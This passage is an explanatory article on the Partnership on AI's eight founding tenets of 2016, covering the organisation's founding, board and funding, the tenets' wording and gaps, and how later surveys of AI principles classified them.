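# The Partnership on AI's Founding Tenets of 2016

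## How the Partnership on AI and its tenets came about

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (the Partnership) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that brings technology companies together with universities, charities and other groups to work out good practice in artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, announced it on 28 September 2016. On its new website they posted eight numbered tenets about how to develop AI responsibly. These were among the first AI principles to come from industry, and surveys of AI ethics have included them ever since. Press reports usually count five founders, because Google owned DeepMind. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline for its tenth anniversary, also counts five.

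The tenets are a principles document, a published set of values or rules that an organisation says should guide AI. They are also soft law, meaning norms meant to guide conduct that no court or regulator can enforce. Self-governance means that an industry writes and applies its own rules with no legal duty to do so. A multi-stakeholder body is one in which companies, academics and civil society groups (charities, rights organisations, campaigners) all take part. The Partnership has always combined elements of self-governance and a multi-stakeholder body, since companies set it up but promised outsiders half the seats on its board.

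### The talks of 2016

According to the founders' account on the Partnership's original website, research scientists at the companies had been discussing the social effects of AI at workshops and conferences, and earlier in 2016 several of them began informal talks about bringing their employers together in a nonprofit. The website's text survives in a blog copy, Ciencia en Canoa's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices* (2016).

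On 1 September, four weeks before the launch, John Markoff of the *New York Times* published a fuller account of the talks, relying largely on people involved who spoke anonymously. His article is still available as a Stanford University repost, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The group had no name yet. A memorandum circulating among the companies gave a tentative plan to announce the group in the middle of the month. DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google, but this had not been settled. The organisers modelled the group on the Global Network Initiative, a human rights effort in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work on free expression and privacy.

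Markoff also reported that people in the industry worried regulators would write rules for AI, so the companies were trying to create a framework for a "self-policing organization", though how it would function was unclear. This is the plainest description of the project as self-governance from before the launch, but it is a reporter's summary. The companies' own launch texts do not mention regulators as a reason for the project.

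On the same day, a Stanford University group with funding from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a report on AI and society. Its panel judged that attempts to regulate "A.I. in general" would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between fields. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the report, told the newspaper that the panel was not against all regulation. David Kenny of IBM also accepted a role for government, but complained that policy often lags behind the technology.

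### What the founders promised

Amazon chose Ralf Herbrich, its director of machine learning, as its representative; Facebook chose Yann LeCun, its director of AI research; IBM chose Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher; and Microsoft chose Horvitz, who ran its research lab in Redmond. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, represented both DeepMind and Google. Horvitz and Suleyman served as interim co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) also lists Greg Corrado of Google among the leaders. Although DeepMind was named separately, it and Google still share one seat, which rotates from year to year.

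Most of the launch promises appeared in the joint press release, which is preserved in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). The promise about public access to discussions appeared only on the website.

- **Board.** There would be "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, put the planned size at ten.
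- **Resources.** The founding members would each contribute money and research. They did not say how much money, but they pledged it for several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.
- **Research.** The Partnership would publish its research under an open licence, on subjects such as ethics, fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems.
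- **Openness.** It would make its actions public, including "much of its discussions, meetings, results, and guidance".
- **Lobbying.** It "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

Some of these commitments are weaker than they look. The word "much" lets the Partnership hold any given discussion in private, and "does not intend" describes a plan that can change. The day after the launch, eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported that details of *all* discussions would be public, which was more than the founders had promised. It was more careful about lobbying, saying that the Partnership would not lobby "for the moment at least". The promise of equal board seats is the one that anyone can check, by counting the board's members.

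The tenets appeared on the same website. McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016), a notice of 3 October, presented them as one way the founders hoped to reach their goals. At that point the board had only company representatives, so no outside trustee had a vote on the wording, though outsiders may have advised on it.

### Why the companies acted then

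The founders wrote on the website that real-world uses of AI had surged over the previous few years, bringing debates about ethics, privacy, bias and economics. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) argued that AI's promise depended on public engagement and transparency as well as good algorithms and data, and called for new models of "collaboration and accountability".

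Horvitz told Xconomy that large datasets, much more powerful computers and better algorithms had arrived together over the previous five to seven years. He said competition pushed companies to go faster, because slightly better algorithms won a great deal more attention, and research on the social consequences had not kept up. He and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, had also studied the public mood by analysing thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. Coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years.

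Reputation mattered too, and the founders were fairly open about it. Herbrich hoped the Partnership would "improve customer trust", and LeCun spoke of the trust that people place in industry researchers. Parloff thought the effort was at least partly meant to defuse public fears. None of this rules out sincere concern. A research scientist can worry about biased algorithms while the employer who pays for the nonprofit worries about regulators, and nothing the founders published shows how much each motive mattered.

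### From a handful of companies to about 140 members

Apple joined four months later, on 27 January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*). The Partnership named it a founding member and wrote that Apple had been collaborating since before the launch. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reported that the founders had asked Apple to join at the outset and it had refused, which is compatible with the Partnership's account.

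The same announcement, part of which MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reproduces, introduced the first full board. Herbrich, Horvitz, LeCun and Rossi kept their seats, Corrado took the one for Google and DeepMind, and Tom Gruber sat for Apple. Opposite them were six independent trustees:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
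- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics

Six against six kept the promise to the letter. It did so by counting OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, on the independent side.

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page now attributes the organisation's founding to a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. However, the September 2016 launch release names only companies as founders, and describes the Partnership as "in discussions" with nonprofit groups.

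Many civil society groups joined the Partnership on AI. One early intake, listed in the Partnership's *New Partners to Strengthen Global Community of Practice*, included the digital rights group Access Now, which later resigned. By September 2019 the Partnership had 100 member organisations in 12 countries, according to its *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019). Another 13 joined in 2025, and the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140. Fewer than one in five of those are companies. The rest are mostly universities, foundations, think tanks and rights groups, with a few public broadcasters and United Nations agencies. A more recent intake, announced as the Partnership's tenth anniversary approached, had a similar mix, with the law firm DLA Piper joining alongside ELLIS Alicante, MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and the Windfall Trust.

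Having more members does not give a group control, though. The board must approve every new member, and the bylaws give companies half of the board seats no matter how few of the members are companies.

### The board today

The bylaws now formalise the 2016 promise by requiring equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. Directors approve the strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership on AI presents this as a safeguard against companies interfering with findings that would hurt their profits.

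The Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, an undated older roster, gives some indication of how well the rule has held. It lists seven company representatives, five outsiders and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership. If Google and DeepMind count as one seat, the companies have six seats and the outsiders have five, or six if Finlay is counted as an outsider. In 2024 the Partnership added six directors to its board, while Horvitz, the founding chair, and Sears, the founding vice-chair, stepped down.

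The roster that followed, in the Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, has eighteen names. Nine are from companies, if OpenAI now counts as one: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine are from the ACLU, the AI Collaborative, the BBC, the Brookings Institution, Brown University, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria, the University of Washington and a disarmament centre in Vienna. If OpenAI is grouped with the non-company members, as it was in 2017, that group outnumbers the companies ten to eight.

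Changes since then have tilted the balance slightly away from the companies. In 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three new directors to replace three departing ones, which should have left equal numbers of company directors and others: Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab, a campaigner for workers' rights, Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor of IBM. But the annual report for 2025 lists only Colclough and King as new directors, and Docktor was not on the roster that December, which left eight company directors and nine others. Rossi, the last of the twelve trustees of January 2017, was among those who left in 2025.

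In 2026 the chair, Jerremy Holland of Apple, stepped down as well. Jatin Aythora of the BBC became chair, with vice-chairs from Capital One and the nonprofit sector. The Partnership on AI did not name a new director from Apple when it announced the change.

### Money and policy work

Multi-year grants from the founding companies supported the Partnership at the start. Its revenue is now 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic, according to its annual report for 2025. Every for-profit member makes a yearly contribution, and the Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot tie to a project. An older version of its governance page listed six philanthropic funders: the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Sloan foundations, Luminate and Pivotal Ventures. The Partnership reported that Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that includes Ford, has more recently given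 $500,000. Ford also has a director on the board, as some corporate funders do.

The Partnership on AI has a small budget. Its *Form 990* (2026), the tax return for 2024, records revenue of about $9.0 million, expenses of $8.4 million and 28 employees. The year before, it spent $1.5 million more than it took in. The return also gives a rough idea of how much the Partnership depends on big donors. It received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. About $15 million of that was the part of each donor's total above roughly $700,000, excluding gifts from governments and publicly supported charities. The $15 million figure does not separate companies from foundations.

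The Partnership's later history fits the founders' statement about lobbying less well than their statement about the board. Stephanie Ifayemi founded a policy department at the Partnership in 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub. In 2025 the Partnership helped draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation, so advice on a code under an existing law arguably doesn't count. But the founders' 2016 wording also covered "other policymaking bodies", and a reader who took it literally might not have expected a policy department.

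In the PDF of its 2025 report, the Partnership on AI still mentions the tenets, thanking its community for helping it to "uphold the tenets that guide us". The matching sentence in the web version omits them, but both versions describe the Partnership's purpose in words close to those of the first tenet: AI that will "benefit and empower as many people as possible".

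## What the eight tenets say and what they leave open

The eight tenets total fewer than 300 words. On the launch website, which Ciencia en Canoa copied in full, they followed a sentence about AI's promise for global challenges such as "climate change, food, inequality, health, and education". Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership to make AI*, published around the time of the launch, also reproduces the tenets.

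Tenets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 are mainly about how the Partnership and the people in it should conduct themselves. Tenets 1, 6 and 7 are about the technology and its effects on people.

| Tenet | Commitment, in paraphrase | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making AI benefit and empower the largest possible number of people | "will seek to ensure" |
| 2 | Teaching and listening to the public; asking stakeholders for feedback and answering their questions | "will educate and listen" |
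| 3 | Open research and discussion on what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law | "are committed to" |
| 4 | The view that AI research and development should involve many kinds of stakeholders and answer to them | "believe" |
| 5 | Working with businesses, and giving them representation, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular industries | "will engage with and have representation from" |
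| 6 | Increasing AI's benefits and dealing with its challenges, by the five means below | "will work to" |
| 6(1) | Protecting people's privacy and security | "working to protect" |
| 6(2) | Understanding and respecting the interests of everyone AI may affect | "striving to" |
| 6(3) | Keeping AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to the effects of their work | "working to ensure" |
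| 6(4) | Making AI robust, reliable and trustworthy, and keeping it within secure limits | "ensuring" |
| 6(5) | Opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights; promoting safeguards and harmless technologies | "opposing", "promoting" |
| 7 | The view that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate | "believe that it is important" |
| 8 | A culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | "strive to create" |

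The split is a little rough. Tenet 4 covers AI research everywhere, not only inside the Partnership, and 6(3) is about researchers rather than machines. Tenet 5, which gives business a voice, was probably meant for companies that use AI rather than build it, since the technology companies that wrote the document already had one. Elsewhere on the website, the founders listed industries that AI might affect, including healthcare, financial services and manufacturing, and planned to involve them. Business is still the only group to which the tenets give "representation". Workers, patients and rights groups come under the looser word "stakeholders". At launch, the Partnership separately promised outsiders equal board seats.

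### Whom the tenets bind

In 2016 the list opened with the words "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets". The tenets then use "we", and it is hard to tell who that is. In tenet 2, "our focus" and "our work" can only refer to the nonprofit. In tenet 6(4), "we" makes more sense as the founding companies, because a nonprofit that builds no AI can hardly ensure that the technology is robust and reliable.

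Some of the companies seem to have worried about that reading. Horvitz told Xconomy that as drafts went back and forth he had the sense of "some legal review going on about the implications of the words for business". He did not say which words the lawyers had looked at, and he did not think anyone felt by the end that the wording was a compromise.

The opening later changed twice. *Partnership on AI* (Horvitz and Suleyman), a version of the website that a blog copied in April 2017, still used the 2016 wording. A year later, the text in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), which the Partnership's first executive director gave to a subcommittee of the US Congress, began "Members of the Partnership on AI share". The Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, an undated page on its old website, goes further with "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets".

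This last wording probably dates from after 18 April 2018, the day of the testimony, unless Lyons's office had adapted the opening for Congress. The latest possible date is harder to establish. On the old website, the *Membership* page had a notice to check back in early 2021, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* page listed Rebecca Finlay as acting executive director, so staff were still updating the site in about 2021. The wording most likely changed between April 2018 and about 2021. The only change to the tenets themselves was that "dialog" became "dialogue".

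The new opening partly resolved the puzzle about "we" by applying the tenets to every member. It also presented them as things members believe and try to do. More recently, the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) made the Partnership the subject again, saying that it upholds the tenets with its community's help. The tenets have also become less prominent. The Partnership settled new statements of its vision, mission and values in 2020 with help from members. Its *About Us* page now gives its values as justice, trust, respect and compassion, and leaves out the tenets.

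The Partnership on AI's published terms of entry contain no rule that an organisation must accept the tenets to join. The Partnership describes an application, a board decision and, for companies, a yearly contribution. When nine organisations joined in May 2019, the Partnership said it had chosen them for what they could add to its research.

Lyons came closest to describing a condition of membership. She told Congress that every member had accepted "as part of their membership" that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm. She added that each was committed to maximising AI's benefits while working on its challenges, which is nearly the opening of tenet 6. She did not mention a signature or a pledge, though an application form or a private agreement could still contain one.

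By comparison, the American Medical Association's *AMA membership terms and conditions* explicitly state that every member "pledges to uphold" the association's principles of medical ethics, and that applicants and members must disclose violations to its lawyers.

### The strength of the verbs

The firmest promises are about meetings and communication. The Partnership "will" educate and listen to the public, and it "will" have representatives from business. An outsider could check both, at least roughly, by looking at its events and membership. The tenets on accountability and interpretability, where outsiders might most want a firm promise, use "believe" instead, so a company can sincerely hold the belief in tenet 7 and still sell a system that nobody can interpret.

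"Seek", "strive" and "work to" are promises of effort. A member keeps them by trying, and the tenets don't specify how hard it must try. "Ensuring" that AI is robust and reliable, in 6(4), sounds like a guarantee of the result, which no developer could keep. But 6(4) is one of the means by which members "will work to" increase benefits and address challenges, so that phrase probably softens it. The later opening softens all the tenets further, because members say only that they will "endeavor to uphold" them. Read literally, a promise to "seek to ensure" something becomes a promise to attempt that effort.

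This caution has a decent defence. No company can guarantee that AI will benefit as many people as possible, since the outcome also depends on governments, customers and competitors. Horvitz made a related point about interpretability when he told Xconomy that the technology for explaining a system's inferences was "way behind" the ability of systems to make them. If the founders had made a firm promise in 2016, they would have known they could not keep it. The defence is weaker for tenet 4, because companies already knew how to answer to outsiders, for instance by publishing reports or submitting to audits, and could have promised to do so.

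### The nearest thing to a prohibition

Tenet 6(5) commits members to opposing the creation or use of any AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights". It is the only part of the tenets that treats a class of AI as unacceptable, and it relies on a standard from outside the industry. Members can decide for themselves what counts as "socially responsible", but they did not write the conventions on chemical weapons or torture, which courts and UN bodies have interpreted for decades.

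It still falls short of a ban, because members agree to "oppose" a technology without expressly promising not to build it, although a company could hardly oppose the development of something while developing it. It is less clear what a member must do about other people's technology. It might lobby, refuse to sell components, or just issue a statement. In 2020 the Partnership on AI publicly opposed a racially biased risk assessment tool, so opposition can at least mean taking a public position against a named product.

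Another difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly bind states, so a company that sells software to a government may argue that any violation is the government's. The words "would violate" weaken that argument because they concern what the technology would do in use, not who has the legal duty. But under the tenets, the seller has to predict before the sale whether the technology would violate human rights.

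The rest of 6(5), on promoting "safeguards and technologies that do no harm", is much vaguer. Xconomy said it resembled the Hippocratic Oath and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to injure people. Taken literally, the commitment would rule out almost all useful technology. Cars and medicines harm some people, and so will AI systems that do a great deal of good.

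### Benefit, accountability and interpretability

Tenet 1 measures benefit by the number of people it reaches. Suppose one AI service gives a million people a dollar's worth of convenience each, and another gives 900,000 people a thousand dollars each. Under a literal reading of tenet 1, the first service is better, though surely few of its drafters would have agreed. The tenet has no rule for dividing the gains, so one company could keep nearly all of them without violating it, as long as many people get something. It also has no rule for losses, so a translator who loses her job to AI but enjoys cheaper software could count as a beneficiary or as a victim. The word "empower" may add a requirement, such as giving people more control over their own lives, but the founders did not define it.

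The founders knew about this gap. In their 2017 letter, Horvitz and Suleyman wrote that AI was poised to generate great wealth but that "it remains uncertain how that wealth will be shared broadly". The Partnership's later FAQ lists the aim of distributing the benefits "as broadly as possible", which again concerns how many people benefit rather than whether their shares are fair. Equity appears only in the current vision statement of a "more just, equitable, and prosperous world", which is not part of the tenets.

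Accountability normally has four parts: someone who must answer, someone they answer to, a matter they answer for, and a consequence if the answer is not good enough. In tenet 4, "AI research and development efforts" must answer, rather than a person or a company. They answer to "a broad range of stakeholders", which could include shareholders and customers as easily as people harmed by an AI system. The tenet specifies neither the matter nor the consequence. Suleyman wrote at the launch that the founders hoped to build new models of accountability, so tenet 4 may have been meant as a statement of intent, with mechanisms to follow. The Partnership's mixed board provides a little accountability, but it oversees the Partnership's strategy and has no authority over what members build.

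In Tenet 7, the founders thought that people should be able to understand AI systems "for purposes of explaining the technology". This limit is puzzling, because an explanation of the technology may not explain a particular decision. A hospital could publish a good account of how its software predicts which patients will return, and a doctor might still not know why it flagged the patient in front of her.

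Horvitz gave Xconomy almost exactly this example, with a doctor asking why a system had rated a patient as high risk. In 2018 Lyons likewise called for systems that can "explain the rationale for inferences". Both wanted more than the tenet's wording guarantees. Tenet 7 supports public education on the narrow reading and explanations of individual decisions on the wider one. Even the wider reading includes no right to challenge a decision and no duty to let an auditor inspect the system.

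### Three invented cases

A member bank might refuse a woman a loan because a model has scored her as a poor risk. The Partnership on AI lists Capital One and JPMorganChase among its partners. Under 6(1) the bank should work to protect her data, and under 6(2) it should try to understand and respect her interests, though this does not require it to lend to her. Tenet 7 gives her a fair claim to learn how such models work. Whether she can learn why this model refused her depends on how one reads "explaining the technology", and tenet 4 gives her nobody to appeal to. US law is already more definite, since it entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons.

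Now suppose the model refuses people from her ethnic group more often than others who repay just as well. Lyons warned Congress about this kind of harm, saying that biased data could exclude groups from financial services. No tenet mentions it. The best basis for an objection is 6(5), because a 1965 UN convention prohibits racial discrimination. That tenet would cover a bank that lowered people's scores because of their race. It is much less certain to cover a model that is not given race but relies on postcodes that correlate with it, and the tenets offer no test for which differences are acceptable.

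A second member sells a city a network of cameras that recognises faces and records where everyone goes. No treaty bans such systems and local law allows this one. Tenet 6(5) may still apply, because it covers violations of conventions *or* human rights. Privacy is a human right, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it. If the company judges that recording everyone's movements is arbitrary, it must oppose the system, which rules out selling it.

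The company could also reach the opposite conclusion. Police will argue that the cameras prevent crime, and tenet 6(1) lists "privacy and security" together without ranking them. Tenet 6(2) requires respect for the interests of all affected parties, including both the people being watched and the victims of crime. The tenets require the company to consider those interests and engage with the people concerned, but they leave the decision to the company, which profits if it makes the sale.

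In the last case, a laboratory has trained a powerful model and is deciding whether to publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outside scientists could then study and improve the model, but criminals could also strip out its safeguards, and the laboratory could not recall the copies. Tenets 3 and 8 support openness, and tenet 1 supports wide access. But tenet 6(4) requires AI that "operates within secure constraints", which the laboratory cannot ensure once others have the weights.

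The conflict is real but smaller than it looks. The open research in tenet 3 is about the "ethical, social, economic, and legal implications of AI", so the tenet supports publishing weights only where others need them to study those implications. Tenet 8 is about a culture among scientists and engineers, and a laboratory might satisfy it by giving vetted researchers access. It also presents openness as a way to "better achieve these goals", so arguably openness should give way when it would defeat 6(4). A defender of release could reply that systems need outside scrutiny to become robust. The tenets have no order of priority that would settle the argument. The Partnership on AI has since published separate guidance on deploying such models safely.

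### What is absent

The words "fairness" and "bias" do not appear in the tenets, though the founders raised both subjects elsewhere. The launch press release listed "fairness and inclusivity" among the subjects for research, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2016), a US body for computing researchers, which quoted it the next day. A Q&A on the same website as the tenets mentioned "biases, and fairness", and Horvitz discussed hidden bias in training data with Xconomy. Nobody involved seems to have explained why a research priority did not become a tenet. Readers can only infer fairness from 6(2) or the human rights clause.

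The tenets also don't commit companies to do anything for the workers they displace, although Tenet 3 covers research on AI's economic implications and the co-chairs' letter acknowledged worries about disruption to work. By 2018 the Partnership had working groups on labour and on fairness, so its work addressed some of what the tenets left out.

The tenets also do not require human control, such as having a person approve important decisions or ensuring that developers can override a system or shut it down. The "secure constraints" of 6(4) might include such controls. The founders' research list also included "collaboration between people and AI systems", but collaboration does not require that people be able to stop the system.

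The tenets apply to weapons only through 6(5), which opposes AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Conventions already banned chemical and biological weapons, so the clause would cover AI built to help make them. In 2016 no convention banned weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, so a member could build those under the tenets unless it judged that they would violate human rights.

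The tenets also don't mention catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could cause disaster on a very large scale. Robustness and reliability are relevant to it, but they are equally relevant to minor failures. By April 2017 the founders had added "containment" and "safety" to the research topics in the Partnership's goals, but they left the tenets unchanged.

The tenets also include no duty for members to report on how they follow them, no right for outsiders to inspect members, and no complaints procedure or penalty. This may not matter much for a promise to listen to the public, since the public can see whether anyone is listening. It matters more for 6(5), because a company can sell a surveillance system under a confidential contract, and outsiders may never learn that there was anything to oppose.

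## How surveys of AI principles have read the tenets

Surveys of AI principles collect documents from companies, governments and campaigners, sort their contents under headings, and count how many documents have something under each. Several include the Partnership on AI's tenets, but they differ on what the tenets cover and what sort of organisation wrote them. One of the best-known surveys of AI ethics finds fairness in every document it covers, including the tenets, although the tenets never use the word "fairness".

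### How early the tenets were

The tenets are the oldest of the 36 documents compared in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), but the sample leaves out earlier rules for AI and robots. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets of principles, including ten rules that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published in *Slate* in June 2016. Microsoft was one of the Partnership's founding companies, and Nadella's rules came out before the tenets.

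Robotics principles predate the tenets. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* lists three laws of responsible robotics that Robin Murphy and David Wood proposed in 2009, and a 2010 set named after the EPSRC, a British research funder. Murphy and Wood's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics", which is firmer than anything in the tenets. Zeng and colleagues deliberately left out traditional robotics principles, so whether the tenets count as early depends partly on how a survey separates robotics from AI.

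### One phrase in three documents

Two later documents have wording very close to that of the tenets. One is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements from a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017. The other is a list of ten principles that UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, published that December. *Principles for AI* (2019), a sourcebook by the consultant Roger Clarke, reprints both.

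| Document | On benefit | On research culture |
|---|---|---|
| The tenets, September 2016 | AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" (tenet 1) | "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers (tenet 8) |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | The same eight words (principle 14) | "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers (principle 4) |
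| UNI Global Union, December 2017 | The same eight words (principle 6) | No counterpart |

Whoever drafted the Asilomar principles may well have read the tenets, since two matches are less likely to be coincidence than one. But the similarity does not prove borrowing, because both texts could draw on an earlier draft, or the same people could have worked on both.

The union's version probably came by way of Asilomar. After the sentence the two documents share, the union's sixth principle says that the prosperity AI creates should be "distributed broadly and equally, to benefit all of humanity". Asilomar's fifteenth principle, which also comes straight after the shared sentence, is nearly the same but says only "shared broadly". The union's addition of "equally" addresses how to divide the gains, which tenet 1 leaves open.

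The repetition makes it hard for a survey to judge agreement. Three documents with the same sentence look like three parties that agree independently, when one may have written the sentence and the other two copied it because they liked the wording.

### Three tenets out of eight

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six documents: the tenets, the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, and sets of principles from the engineers' association IEEE, a European Commission ethics group, and a committee of the British House of Lords. They chose only recent documents that concerned AI and society as a whole and came from reputable multi-stakeholder organisations of at least national scope.

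Floridi and Cowls found 47 principles in the six documents and sorted them under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's power to decide for themselves) and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. The tenets cover every heading except autonomy. Four of the other five documents cover all five headings, and the IEEE set covers three.

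Floridi and Cowls counted only tenets 1, 6 and 7. They explain in a footnote that the eight tenets mix the organisation's own objectives with wider principles for AI, and that they kept only the wider principles. They also dropped Asilomar's five "research issues". Asilomar still supplied 18 of the 47 principles (38%) that their framework draws from six documents, while the Partnership supplied only three.

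Counting the other five tenets probably would not have changed the score. None of them is about leaving people free to make their own decisions, so autonomy would still be missing. The closest any tenet comes to autonomy is the word "empower" in tenet 1, which Floridi and Cowls did count but evidently did not think was enough.

The selection matters more for their larger claim, that the five headings capture "every one of the 47 principles". It is hard to see where tenet 5, on representation for business, would go in a scheme from medical ethics, or where tenet 8 and its near-twin at Asilomar, on a culture of cooperation among researchers, would go. The selection omits tenet 8 and its near-twin, along with Asilomar's fifth principle, which asks rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. There is a reasonable case for leaving some of these statements out, since a promise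 to listen to the public is arguably not a principle for AI at all. Still, the framework fits so neatly partly because the statements least likely to fit it were removed before the rest were sorted.

The exclusion of tenet 4 is the most doubtful, because that tenet covers the whole field. It is also the only tenet that uses the word "accountable", and accountability is half of what explicability means. Floridi and Cowls credited the Partnership with explicability because of tenet 7, which is about understanding AI systems and doesn't mention who is responsible for them.

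The mark for justice is even harder to trace, because the discussion of justice quotes Montreal, Asilomar and the European group but never mentions the Partnership. It also cites Asilomar's principle of "shared benefit", which matches tenet 1, yet Floridi and Cowls quote tenet 1 under beneficence. They therefore treat the same eight words as beneficence in the Partnership's tenets and as justice in Asilomar's principles. Either reading is defensible, and perhaps they meant tenet 1 to count under both headings. But other researchers could easily have given the tenets three headings instead of four.

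### Fairness without the word

Fjeld and colleagues, who worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used broader groupings. They identified 47 principles in their 36 documents (the match with the other survey's total is a coincidence) and gathered them into eight themes:

- privacy
- accountability
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human control of technology
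- professional responsibility
- promotion of human values

Fairness and non-discrimination appears as a theme in all 36 documents. Each theme is a group of related principles, and a document needs only one of them to count. The fairness theme also includes principles on equality and on inclusiveness, both in who designs AI and in who feels its effects. The tenets could qualify through the aim of benefiting as many people as possible, or through the promise in 6(2) to respect the interests of everyone AI may affect. Both are about including people, and neither rules out a biased lending model, so the 100% figure does not show that every document contains a promise against discrimination.

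A stricter method, used by Zeng and colleagues, gives a different result. They chose keywords for ten topics and marked a topic as covered if any of its words appeared in a document. The tenets contain none of their words for fairness ("fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice"). They also contain none of the hand-picked words for transparency, such as "explainable" and "intelligible", even though tenet 7 is plainly about transparency. Zeng and colleagues expected such misses and used software to add words of similar meaning to each list. They also warned that low coverage may only reflect a different emphasis. Keywords can also produce false matches, since "race" can refer to an arms race or to racial bias.

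Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and marked them issue by issue. He counted an issue only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, and relaxed the rule for very short texts. The Partnership got eight marks:

- privacy
- accountability
- fairness
- safety
- the common good
- solidarity and inclusion
- public awareness of AI
- the future of employment

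Two of these are surprising, since the tenets do not mention fairness or jobs. Hagendorff probably read more than the tenets. He gives the length of the Partnership's document as 1,481 words, about five times the length of the tenets. In 2018 the Partnership's website also described six "thematic pillars" for its work, which Clarke reprints. One is called "Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" and another covers labour and the economy.

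But the pillars do not explain the missing marks. Hagendorff gave the Partnership no mark for transparency and openness or for explainability, yet the pillar on fairness has "transparent" in its title and calls for systems that can explain their inferences. The tenets alone should also have earned both marks, since tenets 3 and 8 mention openness and tenet 7 is entirely about explainability. No text he might have used quite fits his marks. Hagendorff seems to have made another mistake when he wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats. His sample includes the Asilomar principles, the twenty-first of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

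He agrees with Floridi and Cowls on autonomy, leaving the Partnership's box for human oversight empty. This omission is the best-supported finding about the tenets in this literature, because two surveys with different methods identified it and the tenets do not mention human control.

Hagendorff finds eight issues covered by the Partnership, slightly below his average of 9.1 for industry documents, compared with 10.5 for those from science. The industry average depends heavily on two very long IEEE volumes, one of them over 100,000 words. Without them, the other six industry documents average 6.8, and the Partnership covers more issues than most of its peers. The table doesn't show whether he found those issues in the tenets or in the other pages he read.

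Clarke gave the Partnership a much lower score. He drew up 50 principles for responsible AI and counted how many of them each of 22 documents reflected at least modestly. The Partnership got 5, against 11 for Asilomar and 7 for Google. However, he scored the Partnership's thematic pillars, not its tenets. The pillars describe research topics, so they would be expected to score low on a checklist of duties. The choice of text can matter a lot. Clarke gave the IEEE's principles 3 out of 50 based on a short extract, while its two full volumes have the most marks, or close to it, in the other table.

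### Who wrote them?

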